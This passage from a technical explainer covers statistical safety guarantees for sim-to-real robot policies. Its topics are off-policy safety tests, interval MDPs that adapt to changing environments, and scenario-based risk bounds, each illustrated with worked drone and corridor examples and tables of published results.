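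Even a correct η bounds only the difference in transition probabilities between simulation and reality. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes gaps in observations, actions, transitions and rewards. If the real robot's camera confuses two cells, for example, the policy chooses an action meant for another state, and η does not account for that.

### Testing a new policy on the old policy's data

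In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) use neither η nor an interval model. They train a candidate policy in a simulator, then test it on real runs of a baseline policy already known to be safe. The candidate does not act in the real system until it passes this test.

The test reweights each recorded run by how much more often the candidate would have made the same choices. Suppose the baseline takes the corridor on 20% of runs and the bridge on 80%, and the candidate does the reverse. Each corridor run gets weight 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each bridge run gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The corridor fails on 9.56% of trips and the bridge on 12%, so the average weighted failure rate is

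0.2 × 4 × 0.0956 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.12 ≈ 0.10

which is the candidate's true failure rate. A betting confidence sequence turns the weighted results into an upper bound. The paper applies this to a discounted total cost and deploys the candidate once the bound falls below a fixed limit.

Simulator quality affects how much real data the test needs, but not whether the test is valid. A poor simulator tends to produce candidates that fail. To test an unlimited sequence of candidates, the method divides a lifetime error budget α into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. When a test succeeds, its share is passed on to later tests. The probability that the method ever deploys an unsafe policy is then at most α.

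As with any method that uses logged runs, the baseline must sometimes take every action that the candidate takes. The method also needs a known cap on the weights. If the real weights exceed it, clipping them makes the candidate look safer than it is, so Tangri and Calliess recommend checking the average clipped weight, which equals 1 when no weight exceeds the cap. The real environment still has to stay the same.

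### Environments that change

A floor remains valid under any change that stays inside the intervals, because the worst case already allows the probabilities to change at every visit. More data narrows the intervals, so the floor tolerates smaller changes. With 1,000 samples, the Clopper–Pearson interval for a corridor cell starts at 0.977, so the floor of 0.80 still holds if every pass probability drops from 0.99 to 0.98. With 100,000 samples, the interval starts at 0.989, and the same drop lowers the corridor's value to 0.817, below the floor of 0.896.

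A guarantee is still possible if the designer knows how fast the probabilities can drift. Suppose a cell gets 100 samples a day and its pass probability changes by at most 0.0005 per day. Hoeffding's bound also holds for independent samples with different probabilities, so the frequency over the last W days is close to the average probability over those days. Today's probability differs from that average by at most 0.0005 × (W − 1)/2. At the robot's error share, the statistical half-width is about 0.17/√W. The sum of the two is smallest, 0.037, at around 50 days, so including years of older data would not narrow the interval.

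Suilen, Simão and colleagues, in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, handle changes of unknown size. Their method keeps an interval [l, u] for each transition and two strengths n₁ ≤ n₂, which state how many samples the current interval is worth. After N new samples, k of which took the transition, the new bounds are

l′ = (n·l + k) / (n + N)

u′ = (n·u + k) / (n + N)

For the lower bound, n is the larger strength n₂ if every successor's new frequency is at or above its old lower bound. Otherwise the new data conflict with the old interval, and n is the smaller strength n₁, so the new data count for more. For the upper bound, n is n₂ if every new frequency is at or below its old upper bound, and n₁ otherwise. Both strengths then increase by N.

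The experiments in the paper start from the interval [0.0001, 0.9999] with strengths 5 and 10. If a corridor cell then has 99 passes in 100 attempts, its interval becomes [0.90, 0.99], with strengths 105 and 110. Suppose the floor then wears down, the pass probability drops to 0.80, and the next 100 attempts contain 80 passes. Because the old samples still count, the interval moves only to [0.85, 0.90], which excludes 0.80. After ten such batches the lower bound is 0.81, still above the new probability.

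To speed this up, Suilen and colleagues cap the strengths. With caps of 20 and 30, the lower bound in the example falls to 0.82 after one batch from the worn floor and to 0.80 after two. The cap limits the weight of old data, so the method converges more slowly in an environment that does not change.

The first experiments compared the method with PAC intervals from Hoeffding's bound, the wider intervals of UCRL2, and single estimates without intervals. They used six fixed environments, with up to a million runs and 100 repetitions each. The updating intervals were the first to produce an optimal policy in every environment, although PAC intervals did about as well in two of them. Policies based on single estimates often performed worse than their model predicted. The interval methods were usually, but not always, conservative.

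The comparison does not test sound PAC intervals. The paper's formula, as printed, divides the half-width by the number of transitions, which narrows the intervals. It should divide the error rate instead, which would widen them. The intervals are also centred on estimates that include prior counts, whereas Hoeffding's bound applies to the observed frequencies.

To test adaptation, Suilen and colleagues used a chain of 30 states with three actions, which advance with probability 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05 and otherwise return to the start. After 100 to 100,000 runs, they swapped the probabilities so that the best action became the worst. Only the updating intervals led to an optimal policy both before and after the swap, and lower caps made them adapt faster. The exploration included random actions, which the method needs to detect that a rejected action has improved. The researchers left PAC intervals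 out of this test because the guarantees "lose all meaning" once the distribution changes.

The updating intervals have no confidence level even when the environment doesn't change. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, note that the learned model is not guaranteed to include the true one, although they describe the method as sound in experiments. The intervals can miss the true probability because their width shrinks like 1/N, while the error of an observed frequency shrinks like 1/√N. After 1,000 crossings of the bridge from the paper's starting values, the interval is 0.01 wide and contains the true 0.88 in about 35% of data sets. In about one in five, its lower bound is above 0.88 and the floor is false. The method is useful for finding a good policy in a changing environment, but the designer needs other evidence to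 certify that policy.

### A new environment every day

A drone may meet different wind every day. Each day's parameters come from an unknown distribution, and each draw gives a different MDP. The 2026 parametric method of Schnitzer and colleagues does not fit this case because it assumes one fixed set of unknown parameters. Pooling all days into one set of counts would repeat the mistake in the door example.

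Instead, the designer samples whole environments. The guarantee for a floor V₀ has the form

Pr(the policy's value is below V₀ in at most a fraction ε of environments) ≥ 1 − β

The floor is the drone's minimum probability of success over runs within one environment. The risk ε is the largest share of environments in which the drone may fall below that floor, and β is the probability that the sampled environments were misleading. A floor of 0.71 with ε = 0.027 and β = 0.01 means that, with confidence 0.99, the drone has at least a 71% chance of success in at least 97.3% of environments.

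Suppose the policy is chosen before sampling and the sampled environments are fully known. Let V₀ be the policy's lowest value in N sampled environments. The policy's value is below V₀ in more than a fraction ε of environments only if all N samples missed the worst fraction ε, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to β gives the risk bound ε = 1 − β^(1/N), which is 0.056 for N = 200 and β = 10⁻⁵.

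Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2024), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, use the same 200 environments to choose the policy and to bound its risk. The environments are fully known, but the policy may overfit them, so the bound grows with the number of samples that determine the solution. They compare two ways of choosing the policy. One merges the environments into an interval MDP, where each transition's interval runs from its lowest to its highest sampled probability. The other improves the policy step by step in whichever sampled environment is currently worst for it.

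For three wind distributions in a drone problem, the results were:

| Wind | Interval MDP: floor | Risk bound | Stepwise method: floor | Risk bound | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.065 | 1 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.077 |
| Mostly one horizontal direction | 0.012 | 1 | 0.102 | 0.440 | 0.068 |
| Mostly the other axis | 0.050 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.163 | 0.095 |

The observed risk is for the stepwise method. The interval MDP does badly because its worst case has the wind pushing the drone left at one obstacle and right at the next, which is unlikely on a single day. Many samples also determine an endpoint of some interval, which raises the risk bound. The bound was 1, which guarantees nothing, on 10 of the paper's 11 problems. The stepwise method took about a day on the uniform wind.

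An earlier method by another group had a risk bound of 0.056 on these problems, but it guarantees only that a good policy exists for each new environment. The drone must know the day's parameters to find that policy. When Rickard and colleagues applied a policy computed for one day's wind to another day, it fell below its floor in 75% to 80% of cases.

### When the sampled environments are unknown too

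Schnitzer and colleagues (2024) remove the requirement that the designer know each sampled environment exactly. They take 600 environments and use half to find a policy and half to verify it. In each verification environment, they learn an interval MDP from runs and compute a lower bound on the policy's performance. Each bound is wrong with probability at most γ = 10⁻⁴. The lowest of the 300 bounds is V₀.

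Requiring all 300 floors to be valid would allow an error probability of up to 300 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.03, which exceeds the total allowance of β = 0.01. The proof therefore allows for a few false floors, without identifying them, and compensates by raising the risk bound to ε = 0.027, compared with 0.015 for fully known environments. Solving the printed equation for its best setting gives about 0.022, so the published bound is valid but not the tightest available.

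The designer can also discard the lowest floors, which gives a higher V₀ at a higher risk. The table compares the guarantees with the policies' true values, which the method does not see, and with the risk in 1,000 new environments:

| Model | Lowest true value | Certified floor | Risk bound | Observed risk | Risk bound, 10 discarded | Observed risk, 10 discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.057 |
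| Aircraft | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| Vehicle | 0.785 | 0.777 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.075 | 0.033 |

The floors are close to the true values partly because the method used up to a million runs in each environment. The drone's floor also implies that its average performance over all days is at least 0.71 × 0.973 ≈ 0.69, with the same confidence. A high average does not imply a high floor, because a drone that always succeeds on 90% of days and always crashes on the rest still averages 0.9.

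The experiments use the disputed Wilson interval, but the designer could use Clopper–Pearson instead. The theorem works with any valid lower bound for each environment, so the designer could get this bound by counting successful runs instead of learning a model.

The guarantee applies to new environments from the distribution that produced the samples, so a drone certified on 300 summer days is not certified for winter. The theorem also requires independent samples. Weather on consecutive days is usually similar, so 300 days in a row provide less evidence than the formula assumes. Covering rare conditions takes many more environments. The designer would have to sample about 4,600 environments to bring the risk bound down to 0.001 at 99% confidence, even if each were fully known.
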